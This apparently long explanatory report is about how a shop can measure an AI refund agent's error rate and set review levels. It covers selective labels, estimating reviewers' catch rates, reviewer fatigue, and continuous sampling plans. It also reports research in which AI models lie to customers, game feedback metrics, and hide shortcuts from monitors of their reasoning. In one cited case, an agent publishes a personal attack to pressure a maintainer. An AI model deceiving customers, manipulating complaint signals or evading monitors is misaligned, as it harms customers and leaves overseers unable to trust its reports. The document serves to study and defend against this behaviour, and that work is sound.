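A judge deciding on bail can learn whether a defendant would commit another crime only by releasing them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses this example, from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, to explain *selective labels*, where past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. Doctors call a version of this problem verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. If only patients who seem ill get the definitive test, their results give a misleading picture of how accurate a diagnosis is for everyone.

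In the refund shop, reviewers' verdicts exist only for reviewed cases. This does little harm when the shop picks cases at random, but many organisations would rather review the risky ones. In the earlier example, 200 of the day's cases are disputed claims, with serious errors in 3% of them, and 800 are simple, with errors in 0.5%. If the shop reviewed all the disputed claims and nothing else, it would stop 4.8 errors a day instead of 1.6, with the same number of reviews. But if the error rate in simple cases then rose to 2%, 12 more errors a day would reach customers, and the shop wouldn't know until they complained, because reviewers would still find 4.8 errors a day.

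The problem gets worse if the shop also uses the reviewers' findings to decide which cases look risky. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a model retrained only on the outcomes revealed by its own decisions can end up as far from the right model as its settings permit. In their example, every applicant has a positive outcome, but the model accepts only one type, which makes up a tenth of applicants. Retraining on complete data would lead to the lowest setting, which gives both types the same score, but retraining on only the accepted applicants' outcomes leads to the highest setting, which favours the accepted type as strongly as possible. This happens even though nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model.

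Valdrighi and colleagues assume a range of possible outcomes for the unseen cases and plan for the worst case in that range. In a simulated lending application, this performed nearly as well as knowing every outcome. Without any assumptions, however, the error rate on the shop's unreviewed simple cases could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The shop needs to review at least some simple cases to narrow that range.

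Who picks the cases for review also matters. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a decision-maker such as a judge may act on information that isn't in the records. If reviewers pick refund cases that feel wrong to them, nobody can work out afterwards how likely each case was to be picked. A computer should therefore draw the cases at random and record each one's probability of review at the time of the draw.

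### Estimating the agent's own error rate

Reviewers see what the agent decided before they change anything, so their findings can measure the agent directly. If they check n randomly chosen cases and find F serious errors, then

agent's error rate ≈ F / (n × c).

This is a special case of a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the general version:

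true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity, the share of real cases that the test detects, corresponds to the catch rate. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test clears. The simple formula assumes perfect specificity, meaning that reviewers never flag a correct decision as an error. If they wrongly flagged 0.5% of correct decisions, the shop would estimate an error rate of about 1.6% for an agent whose true rate is 1%. A second person should therefore confirm each error before the shop counts it.

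In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

Suppose reviewers check 6,000 of the refund agent's cases, chosen at random, in a month and find 48 confirmed errors. In a separate test, they catch 80 of 100 seeded errors, so the estimated catch rate is 80%. The agent's estimated error rate e is then 48 / (6,000 × 0.8) = 1.0%.

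The uncertainty has two sources, the number of errors found and the number of seeded errors, m. If f is the share of reviewed cases with an error found, here 0.8%, then

variance = f(1 − f) / (n × c²) + e²(1 − c) / (m × c).

The first term is 0.0000021 and the second is 0.00000025. The standard error is the square root of their sum, or about 0.15 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 1.3%. A month of reviews is therefore enough to rule out an error rate of 2%. With only 20 seeded errors, the interval would widen to about 0.6% to 1.4%.

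These findings also arrive without the 30-day lag. Reviewers find 1.6 errors a day, fewer than the 2.5 that lead to complaints, but a CUSUM of their findings would detect a doubling in about 11 days, compared with 37 for complaints. About 95 extra errors would reach customers before the alarm, instead of about 310. At a 5% review rate, reviewers would find only 0.4 errors a day, and the same CUSUM would take about 45 days. Cutting review therefore lets more errors through and makes the next deterioration harder to detect.

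### Weighting when riskier cases get more review

The shop can review risky cases more often without losing its estimate, as long as every case has some chance of review. Let p be a case's recorded probability of review. Each error found then counts 1/p times:

agent's error rate ≈ (sum of 1/p over the errors found) / (N × c).

Suppose the shop still reviews 200 cases a day, but picks half of the disputed claims and one in eight of the simple cases.

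| Type of case | Cases | Chance of review | Errors found | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 200 | 1/2 | 2.4 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Simple | 800 | 1/8 | 0.4 | 8 | 3.2 |

The weighted total is 8, and 8 / (1,000 × 0.8) gives the correct error rate of 1%. Without the weights, the shop would take the 2.8 errors caught in 200 reviews, calculate 2.8 / (200 × 0.8), and get 1.75%. A rule based on that figure would raise or lower review depending on how the shop had picked the cases. This plan stops 2.8 errors a day, compared with 1.6 under purely random review, and estimates the error rate slightly more precisely.

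However, the weights can become too large. If the shop reviewed only 1% of simple cases, each error found in those cases would count as 100, and the estimate would jump each time. The catch rate may also differ between types of case, for example if disputed claims are harder to judge. The shop should then divide each type's findings by that type's catch rate.

### Why approvals and corrections are poor substitutes

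Several of the 2026 designs count how often reviewers approve or correct the agent's decisions. This is much easier, but few corrections may just mean that the reviewer is inattentive, as Weber and Taneja acknowledge. If the refund agent's error rate doubles to 2% while the catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, reviewers still correct 1.6 decisions a day, although more than twice as many errors reach customers.

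This ambiguity arises in code review. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in public projects. Their average approval rate for the agents' code rose from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second. Approval of code written by people showed no such trend, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues cannot rule out that the agents' code improved. They suggest that defect rates after acceptance would be the best test, but their data didn't include these.

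An automatic check can have the same problem. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, the gate meant to block bad versions of the agent reported no failures, while people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. A language model that graded the conversations often detected such problems, but the gate didn't use its grades. Dividing the gate's findings by its catch rate can't give the true number of defects here, because the findings and the catch rate are both zero.

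### What Anthropic's testers missed

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some of the most direct evidence on how closely people check agents. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. The 97% approval rate doesn't show on its own that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe.

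Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline during the session.

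Anthropic ran the study and sells the product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about damage, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Some of the decline during sessions may also have occurred because people who click quickly see more prompts and so make up more of the later data. Still, only a large bias could close the gap between 13.6% and 89%. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so adding a person like these testers behind the check would have helped very little.

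From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. It based the decision on user output and on direct safety tests, which included this experiment, simulated attacks by outside firms, and attempts to hijack the agent through instructions hidden in web pages and files. Business users who adopted the automated check submitted about 25% more code changes, but that figure alone could not have shown whether dangerous commands were getting through.

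Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and the flagged sessions may not be typical.

Refund reviewers would probably do better than programmers interrupted in the middle of a task, because checking cases is their job. But if they caught only 13.6% of errors and the shop assumed they caught 80%, it would estimate the agent's error rate at 0.17% when the true rate was 1%. If the shop knew the true catch rate, it would count each error found as more than seven, so its estimate would be correct on average but much less certain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that estimates are unstable in the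 same way when AI judges detect errors poorly.

### Reviewers who tire

If attention fades with every prompt, more review could make people less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a model. An automatic guard gives each of 125 proposed agent actions a risk score, and sends those above a threshold to a human reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action on the kth review is

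max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, k − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, but only a fifth of dangerous actions from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
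| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety therefore follows an inverted U, improving as the reviewer sees more actions and then getting worse. Turan says this is a modelling result, not a human study. The shape of the curve follows from how quickly the reviewer is assumed to tire.

The result also depends on the guard being better than chance at picking out dangerous actions. When it sends more actions for review, most of the additional ones are harmless, and they use up the reviewer's attention before the dangerous ones arrive. If the refund shop picked its cases at random, each additional case would add less to the number of errors caught by a reviewer who tired in this way, but the daily total would never fall.

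Increasing random review can still reduce the number of errors stopped if the heavier workload makes people rush every case. The number stopped each day is N × e × r × c, so a higher review rate (r) helps only if the catch rate (c) falls by a smaller factor than the review rate rises. Going from 20% to full review with the same staff would multiply the workload by five. The shop would then stop fewer errors than before if the catch rate fell below 16%. Anthropic's testers had a catch rate slightly below that.

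### Measuring the catch rate at each review rate

The shop can measure the catch rate with seeded errors. If reviewers catch 80 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Reviewers must not be able to recognise the seeded cases, and the shop must ensure that no seeded decision takes effect.

Seeded errors should be about as hard to spot as real ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked on tasks in which a coding agent sometimes introduced a defect that passed the visible tests. The share who found and fixed the defect ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the choice of seeded errors could greatly change how good the same reviewers look. Asking reviewers how sure they are is no substitute for seeding errors, because participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed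 a defect.

Seeding also changes how people review. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied people looking for cancerous cells in images of blood. In a laboratory experiment where only 10% of images showed a cancerous cell, participants missed 51% of those images. In a field experiment with 290 people, 20% of the ordinary images showed a cancerous cell. Raising the share among the seeded images from 20% to 50% made participants miss fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images too, but also raise more false alarms. These participants received feedback on every seeded image, which probably strengthened the effect.

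This could mislead the refund shop when it compares review rates. Seeding a hundred errors a month raises the share of reviewed cases that contain an error from 1% to 2.6% at a 20% review rate, but to about 7% at a 5% rate. Reviewers might catch a larger share of errors at the lower rate simply because they see errors more often. Keeping seeded errors at the same share of reviewed cases would avoid this, but collecting 100 of them at the 5% rate would then take four months instead of one. The shop should also keep seeding after the test, since reviewers may become less alert if it stops.

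Reviewers' beliefs about the agent's error rate may affect how carefully they check, too. Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs containing nine figures each. When the instructions said that the writer made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may react differently, but a manager who tells reviewers that review is being cut because the agent has done well gives them a reason to check less carefully.

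The shop therefore needs a separate catch rate for each review rate it uses. Suppose the agent's error rate doubles to 2%, an alarm goes off, and the shop moves to full review with the same staff. If the extra work cuts the catch rate from 80% to 40%, reviewers find 8 of the day's 20 serious errors. The shop would calculate an error rate of 1% if it used the old catch rate, conclude that the agent was back to normal, and cut review again.

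## Checking whether the agent can influence the signal

The number of complaints depends on how many errors the agent makes, how many of them review catches, and what share of the affected customers complain. Most of the calculations so far have assumed that 30% complain. But the agent writes the messages those customers read, so it can change that share.

In the earlier example, a new version makes serious errors in 2% of cases instead of 1%, but its manner is so soothing that only 15% of the affected customers complain. These changes cancel out, so confirmed complaints for one day's cases stay at 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.84 × 0.15 = 2.5. A detector that uses only complaints therefore cannot detect the change, even though about 3,000 more errors reach customers in a year.

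If the agent's manner discouraged slightly more complaints, so that only 12% of customers who received an error complained, complaints would fall to 2.0 a day. A shop that still assumed 30% would calculate an error rate of 0.8% and might cut review to 5%. Then 19.2 errors a day would reach customers, but complaints would rise only to 2.3 a day, still fewer than with the old version.

An agent can come to influence the outcome signal in three ways. Its developers may train it on complaints or ratings. People may try several versions and keep the ones with the best figures. Or the agent may know that the figures determine how much review it gets and plan to improve them. Training and selection can produce this behaviour without the agent intending it, and the evidence for them is stronger than the evidence for planning.

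### Training on the signal

Some of the best evidence from real users comes from Meta, where Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot partly to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji users can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, but the team had good reasons to trust the signal. New users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active in their second week. The team also built a model to predict hearts, and across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of live tests. However, nobody had directly trained those ten versions to win hearts.

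The team then trained three versions that differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often attach a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still writing. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original. A refund agent that learned the same habit would close cases warmly and early, and customers with unsolved problems would have to start again.

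*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on developing a commercial chatbot, describes similar trouble with thumbs-up ratings. Users tend to rate the final answer but not a clarifying question, so a model that predicts their ratings scores a long answer higher than a useful question. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training the chatbot directly on these predictions. They still use the predictions to help rank candidate replies, which presumably also pushes the chatbot toward long answers, though less strongly.

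Training a model for user satisfaction can also make it less honest. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared two small open models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The share of deceptively positive claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the models had no information about whether something was good, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the information was unfavourable.

The same thing can happen when developers train against a sign of trouble instead of towards a sign of success. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During the run, talk of shortcuts fell by 61%, but features of solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The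 share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

Anyone who counted the mentions would have concluded that the model was improving. A shop that penalises its agent for every reply that draws a complaint runs the same risk, because the agent could avoid penalties either by making fewer errors or by making them harder to notice.

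### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Averages may not reveal this kind of damage. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models in four settings on positive and negative feedback from users simulated by other language models. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is small and old by current standards.

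| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about an error | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the action | Leave out the risks |
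| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The booking setting is the most similar to the refund agent's. The booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users who heard about it tended to give negative feedback. The model almost always behaved well at first, but within a few rounds of training it was lying about bookings.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only a small share of users easy to sway and gave the model background information about each user. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This model scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

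The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety training into every round. This improved the model's scores on the standard tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

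Because the users were simulated, it is hard to say how often this would happen in practice, and the researchers call the risky-action setting unrealistic. But the results show that a small group of users can be enough for it to happen. Suppose 2% of the refund shop's customers, or 20 a day, accept whatever the agent tells them, and the agent learns to wrongly refuse ten more of them each day. This doubles its error rate to 2%. If none of those ten would ever complain, complaints stay at 2.5 a day, and the share of affected customers who complain falls to 15%. These totals are the same as if the agent had soothed everyone a little.

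### Selection by people

The shop can get this result without training anything, for example by trying four versions of the agent's instructions and keeping the one that gets the fewest complaints.

| Version | Error rate | Affected customers who complain | Complaints a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 30% | 2.5 |
| B | 0.8% | 35% | 2.4 |
| C | 1.2% | 20% | 2.0 |
| D | 2.0% | 11% | 1.8 |

The shop would choose D, which makes the most errors. B makes the fewest, but it loses to C and D because it explains its refusals clearly enough for customers to see when a refusal is wrong. This can happen even if no version has learned anything from customers. As long as the versions differ in manner, the shop's choice can favor those whose errors customers are less likely to notice.

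OpenAI made a choice like this when it launched the flattering GPT-4o update after good user ratings. Han and colleagues suggest blocking the release of any version with a lower predicted rate of hearts. They would also require checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because hearts alone mainly capture a cheerful tone. Their model for predicting hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so a release test based on it would do little to stop the release of a friendly but inaccurate version.

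Competition between agents can have a similar effect. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents revised their strategies while competing in a simulated bidding contest. They drifted towards deception without being told to, and honest strategies became a disadvantage. Because the agents revised their own strategies, the study is only indirect evidence about what happens when people choose between versions.

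### What an outer loop can bring out

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show how selection can produce behaviour that ordinary training doesn't. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. The incentive to drive readers away is always present, but it stays *hidden* if it doesn't affect what the algorithm learns. This can happen when training rewards only the current prediction, regardless of which readers return later.

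The researchers built two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should follow any incentive its training reveals.

- **Prediction.** The learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess is zero for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next turn. A learner fails the test if it guesses badly now and so makes its next task easier.
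- **A game.** The learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating costs it half a point this round and earns it one point next round. Training rewards only the current round, so the learner ought to defect every time, and it fails if it mostly cooperates.

Cooperation counts as failure here because it stands for any investment in changing the world so that later scores come out higher.

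Learners with ordinary training almost always passed. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and copies of the best-scoring fifth regularly replace the worst-scoring fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests.

The goal was the same as before, and each learner's own training still rewarded only the current step. But a learner that happened to cooperate earlier had already received the benefit by the time the outer loop compared scores, so it was more likely to be copied. Larger populations failed more often because they were more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner. Some learners failed even when the outer loop compared scores after every step, likely because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, which raised its score.

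The researchers tried to fix this with *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner in that copy, so the learner that cooperated gains no advantage over its rivals. In the unit tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small populations with very frequent comparisons still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

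Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where readers became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put on top and came back more often if they liked that topic. The outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also sped up changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. Context swapping may have failed because these changes last. They accumulate over hundreds of steps, whereas an action in the unit tests affects only the next step. If similar learners push readers the same way in every copy of the simulation, a learner moved to another copy will find readers who already suit it.

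Context swapping would help the refund shop even less. It removes rewards that a learner would collect later for its effects, but a soothing refusal affects whether the same customer complains about the same case, so sending the agent to different customers the next day would not help.

### Is the review rule an outer loop?

An outer loop needs agents that differ, a score that includes the effects of their actions, and a way for high scorers to influence what runs next. A rule that cuts review when complaints are low clearly provides such a score, because confirmed complaints arrive after customers have read the agent's messages and so reflect any effect the messages had on whether they complained.

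One objection is that the rule, on its own, changes only the review rate, and this is right for a single unchanging agent. Most deployed models have fixed weights, meaning the numbers set in training no longer change. If the shop runs one such model with the same instructions and no memory, the agent will handle tomorrow's cases as it would have if nobody had measured anything. A lower review rate is then an undeserved reward, but the agent doesn't learn from it.

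Few organisations keep an agent unchanged for long, however. The shop edits the instructions, changes the model and compares suppliers. Versions that get less review need fewer reviewers and cost less to run, so managers have a reason to keep them and copy their instructions elsewhere, and are likely to drop versions that trigger more review. If fewer complaints lead to lower costs, and the shop chooses which versions to keep based on cost, it has an outer loop, even if nobody thinks of it as training.

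Some agents keep notes from earlier cases and consult them later. If the notes record which replies did well on the metric, the metric will influence the agent's behaviour without any change to its weights. A developer may also use "successful" conversations as examples for the next model. At Meta, runbooks qualify for release without human review partly because they caused no incidents, which would favour both harmless runbooks and ones whose harm nobody notices.

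How much this matters depends on how many versions compete and how often. A shop that chooses between two versions a year selects only weakly for their manner, and most of the difference in their complaint counts will come from chance or real differences in quality. A supplier whose software tries hundreds of variations each week, and keeps those that get the least review across all its customers, is much closer to the experiments with large populations. In both cases, the remedy is to choose between versions by carefully checking their decisions and to leave complaints out of the choice. The review rule can then still use complaints without affecting which version is kept.

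### Agents that know what the signal controls

An agent could also influence the metric deliberately, but only if it knew or guessed that fewer complaints mean less review, and preferred less review. There seems to be no published case of a deployed agent soothing customers to reduce its review. The related evidence is about whether agents deceive customers for other reasons.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents in eight areas, including retail refunds. The researchers first asked each model a neutral question to confirm that it knew what the customer was owed. They then gave it a private business reason to deny the claim, such as keeping costs down, without telling it to lie. On average, the models made false claims in about a quarter of these cases. GPT-5.5 never lied, Claude Opus 4.8 almost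 never did, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half.

The simulated customers varied in how much they trusted the agent at the start. Among the 11 models that lied often enough to compare, suspicious customers detected 72% of the lies and trusting customers only 32%. Real customers may behave differently, but the pattern suggests that an agent good at winning trust would receive fewer complaints about its false statements.

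These agents had a business motive, and nothing in the experiment connected complaints to review. Other evidence suggests that some agents respond to how people judge their work. *why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to pass off failed work as finished depended partly on what it believed about checking and grading. Anthropic (2026) describes a real case in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected an agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision.

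The newest models may be better in this respect. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The shop should still test the model it uses, since models of about the same age differed so much in how often they lied to customers. Training or selection can give even an honest model a misleading manner, so a good result on an honesty test doesn't make the complaint count reliable.

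### Tracing the paths

The shop should first list the steps that must occur for an error to become a confirmed complaint, and what the agent could do at each one. The shares below are invented, but they multiply to the usual 30%.

| Step | Share of customers who get past it | How the agent could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer realises the decision was wrong | 60% | It cites a rule that doesn't exist |
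| She decides to complain | 65% | It sympathises, or offers a small voucher |
| The complaint reaches the shop | 90% | It leaves out the link, or promises to pass the complaint on |
| Staff confirm the complaint | 85% | It writes a misleading summary of the case |

If the agent lowered each share by about a sixth, so that, say, 50% of customers realised the decision was wrong instead of 60%, the total would fall from 30% to 15%. A change of that size at any one step could easily go unnoticed. The shop should also look for ways the agent could influence the signal that are not in the table. For example, an agent that keeps asking for more documents may cause some customers to give up before it reaches a decision, and those cases might never appear in the figures.

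Some of these paths are easy to close. The shop can send the complaint link itself, in a separate message that the agent cannot edit. Staff who investigate complaints can read the order and payment records before the agent's summary. For refusals, the shop can add a fixed paragraph that states the rule and what the customer can do if she disagrees.

### Keeping the metric away from the agent

Complaints and ratings should stay out of the agent's training, the examples in its instructions and any memory it keeps. This has a drawback, because complaints contain useful information about what goes wrong. The shop can still use that information by having a person read a confirmed complaint, find the underlying mistake and correct it, for instance by updating a returns policy the agent had misread. The agent then learns the right rule rather than which replies people complain about.

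The agent should also not see the metric or know what the metric controls. It doesn't need to know its complaint count, its review rate, or which cases people will review. The shop should check both the agent's instructions and what it can reach through its tools, because an agent with access to the company's email or shared documents may find the rule there. Secrecy takes little effort, but it is only a partial protection, since a capable model can guess that customer-service agents are judged on complaints.

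### An experiment with the messages

The shop can test directly whether the agent's manner affects complaints. It lets the agent decide every case as usual, then, in a random half of the unreviewed cases, replaces the agent's message with a plain one that gives the decision, the reason and how to complain. The decisions are equally good in both halves, so any difference in confirmed complaints must come from the messages.

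Suppose the agent has a 2% error rate, and 15% of affected customers complain after its own message but 30% after the plain one. The shop would then confirm 3 complaints per 1,000 cases with the agent's message and 6 with the plain one. It would need about 7,800 cases in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 800 unreviewed cases a day, that takes about 20 days, plus the usual 30 to confirm the last complaints. A shop that handles 50 cases a day would need more than a year, so it would do better to use the plain message for all refusals.

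### Asking customers who did not complain

Complaints come only from customers whom the agent's manner didn't dissuade from complaining, so the shop also needs to hear from the others. It can contact a random sample of customers with unreviewed cases, whether or not they complained, and compare their accounts with the records. A customer may know things the records don't show, such as that the agent told her an appeal would be pointless, or that the money never arrived.

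Suppose the shop contacts 800 such customers in a month, about 27 a day. If it recognises every serious error among them, it should find about 8 when the agent's error rate is 1% and 16 when it is 2%. If it treats 13 or more errors as a warning, it has about an 81% chance of noticing that the rate has doubled, and about a 6% chance of a false alarm in a month when the rate is still 1%. Some people won't answer, and those who do may not be typical, so the shop should also check the records of those who didn't answer.

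The same calls show what share of affected customers had already complained and why the others hadn't. The shop should wait about two weeks before calling, so that people have time to complain on their own, and leave complaints prompted by the calls out of the metric. It needs about 50 affected customers to distinguish a complaint share of 15% from the usual 30%, which would take about three months if the agent's error rate is 2%. If most of the customers who hadn't complained belong to one group, such as people with little English, that could be a sign of the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

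### Comparing complaints with audits

The last check uses data the shop already has. If the metric improves and the errors found in random review do not, the metric is suspect. A simple way to follow this is to divide the confirmed complaints about a month's cases by the errors that reviewers found among the same month's cases. If s is the share of affected customers who complain, r the review rate and c the catch rate, then

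complaints / errors found = s × (1 − r × c) / (r × c).

The agent's error rate cancels out of the ratio because more errors raise complaints and reviewers' findings in the same proportion. For the refund agent the ratio is 0.3 × 0.84 / 0.16, or about 1.6, which in an ordinary month means 76 complaints and 48 errors found. With the soothing agent, complaints would stay at 76 but reviewers would find 96 errors, so the ratio would fall to 0.8. A month of data on each side is enough to distinguish the two fairly reliably, although the shop has to wait for the complaints to mature. The shop would notice the doubling sooner from reviewers' findings alone, but it needs the ratio to see that it can no longer trust the complaints. It must recalculate the normal ratio whenever it changes the review rate, since at 5% the ratio would be 7.2.

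The ratio can mislead if the agent's soothing explanations also influence reviewers. Suppose the explanations halve the catch rate, so that reviewers still find 1.6 errors a day, as in the earlier example of inattentive reviewers. Then 18.4 errors a day would reach customers, but complaints would rise only from 2.5 to 2.8 a day, and the ratio only from 1.6 to 1.7.

To guard against this, reviewers should decide from the records what the customer is owed before they read what the agent wrote. The seeded errors used to measure how many errors reviewers catch should come with explanations in the current agent's style, since reviewers who easily catch a bluntly worded error may miss the same error when the explanation is persuasive. Seeded cases that test the agent are less dependable, because recent models often identify such cases as likely tests and may handle them more carefully than real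 ones.

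## Writing the rule that raises and lowers review

Factories have used inspection results to decide how much to inspect since the 1940s. In 1943 Harold Dodge of Bell Laboratories published a plan for doing this on production lines where items come off one after another. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) reviews that plan and its many successors. Dodge's problem was similar to the refund shop's, since checking every item was expensive and nobody knew the current defect rate.

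### Dodge's plan

The plan, called CSP-1, has two steps:

1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items. As soon as an inspected item is defective, return to step 1.

Inspectors replace each defective item they find with a good one. Suppose each item is defective with probability p, independently of the others, and let q = 1 − p. Step 1 then lasts (1 − q^i) / (p × q^i) items on average, and step 2 lasts 1 / (f × p). From these two lengths, Dodge worked out the share of items that inspectors check:

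share inspected = f / (f + (1 − f) × q^i).

Defects get through only among the other items, so the average share of outgoing items that are defective is

p × (1 − f) × q^i / (f + (1 − f) × q^i).

With i = 100 and f = 0.1, the plan works out like this:

| Defective before inspection | Share inspected | Defective after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
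| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

The last column peaks at about 1.1%, when roughly 2% of items are defective. It is lower elsewhere because a better process makes fewer defects and a worse one spends most of its time under full inspection. The factory can therefore promise its customers this limit without knowing p.

### A producer that reacts to inspection

That promise assumes that quality doesn't depend on how much inspection is going on. Imagine a producer whose items are all good under full inspection and all defective under sampling. Inspectors see 100 good items and start sampling one in ten. On average they need ten items to hit the first defective one, so nine get through before full inspection returns. Each cycle has 110 items and lets nine defects out:

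(1/f − 1) / (i + 1/f) = 9/110 = 8.2%.

This is more than seven times the limit under Dodge's assumption. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still guarantees a limit without the assumption, but a different one. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959) derived this limit in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* for the case where every item has the same chance of inspection during sampling. Hryniewicz gives the formula above. It holds only if the sample is unpredictable. If inspectors took every tenth item, a producer who knew this could keep making the other nine defective.

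Critics have called figures like the 8.2% unrealistic. According to Hryniewicz, White showed in 1965 that such a figure describes a process run by an all-knowing "evil demon" who tries to outwit the inspector. In 1964, Hillier proposed a milder test, in which an acceptable process suddenly gets worse and stays that way. For the plan above, his formula gives at most about eight defects more than the 1.1% limit would permit.

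The demon is somewhat less far-fetched when the producer is an AI agent, because recent models often recognise tests and might also recognise heavy review. The shop could also produce the same pattern by accident if it tends to release new versions while review is light. Each new version would then get light review because of an earlier version's record.

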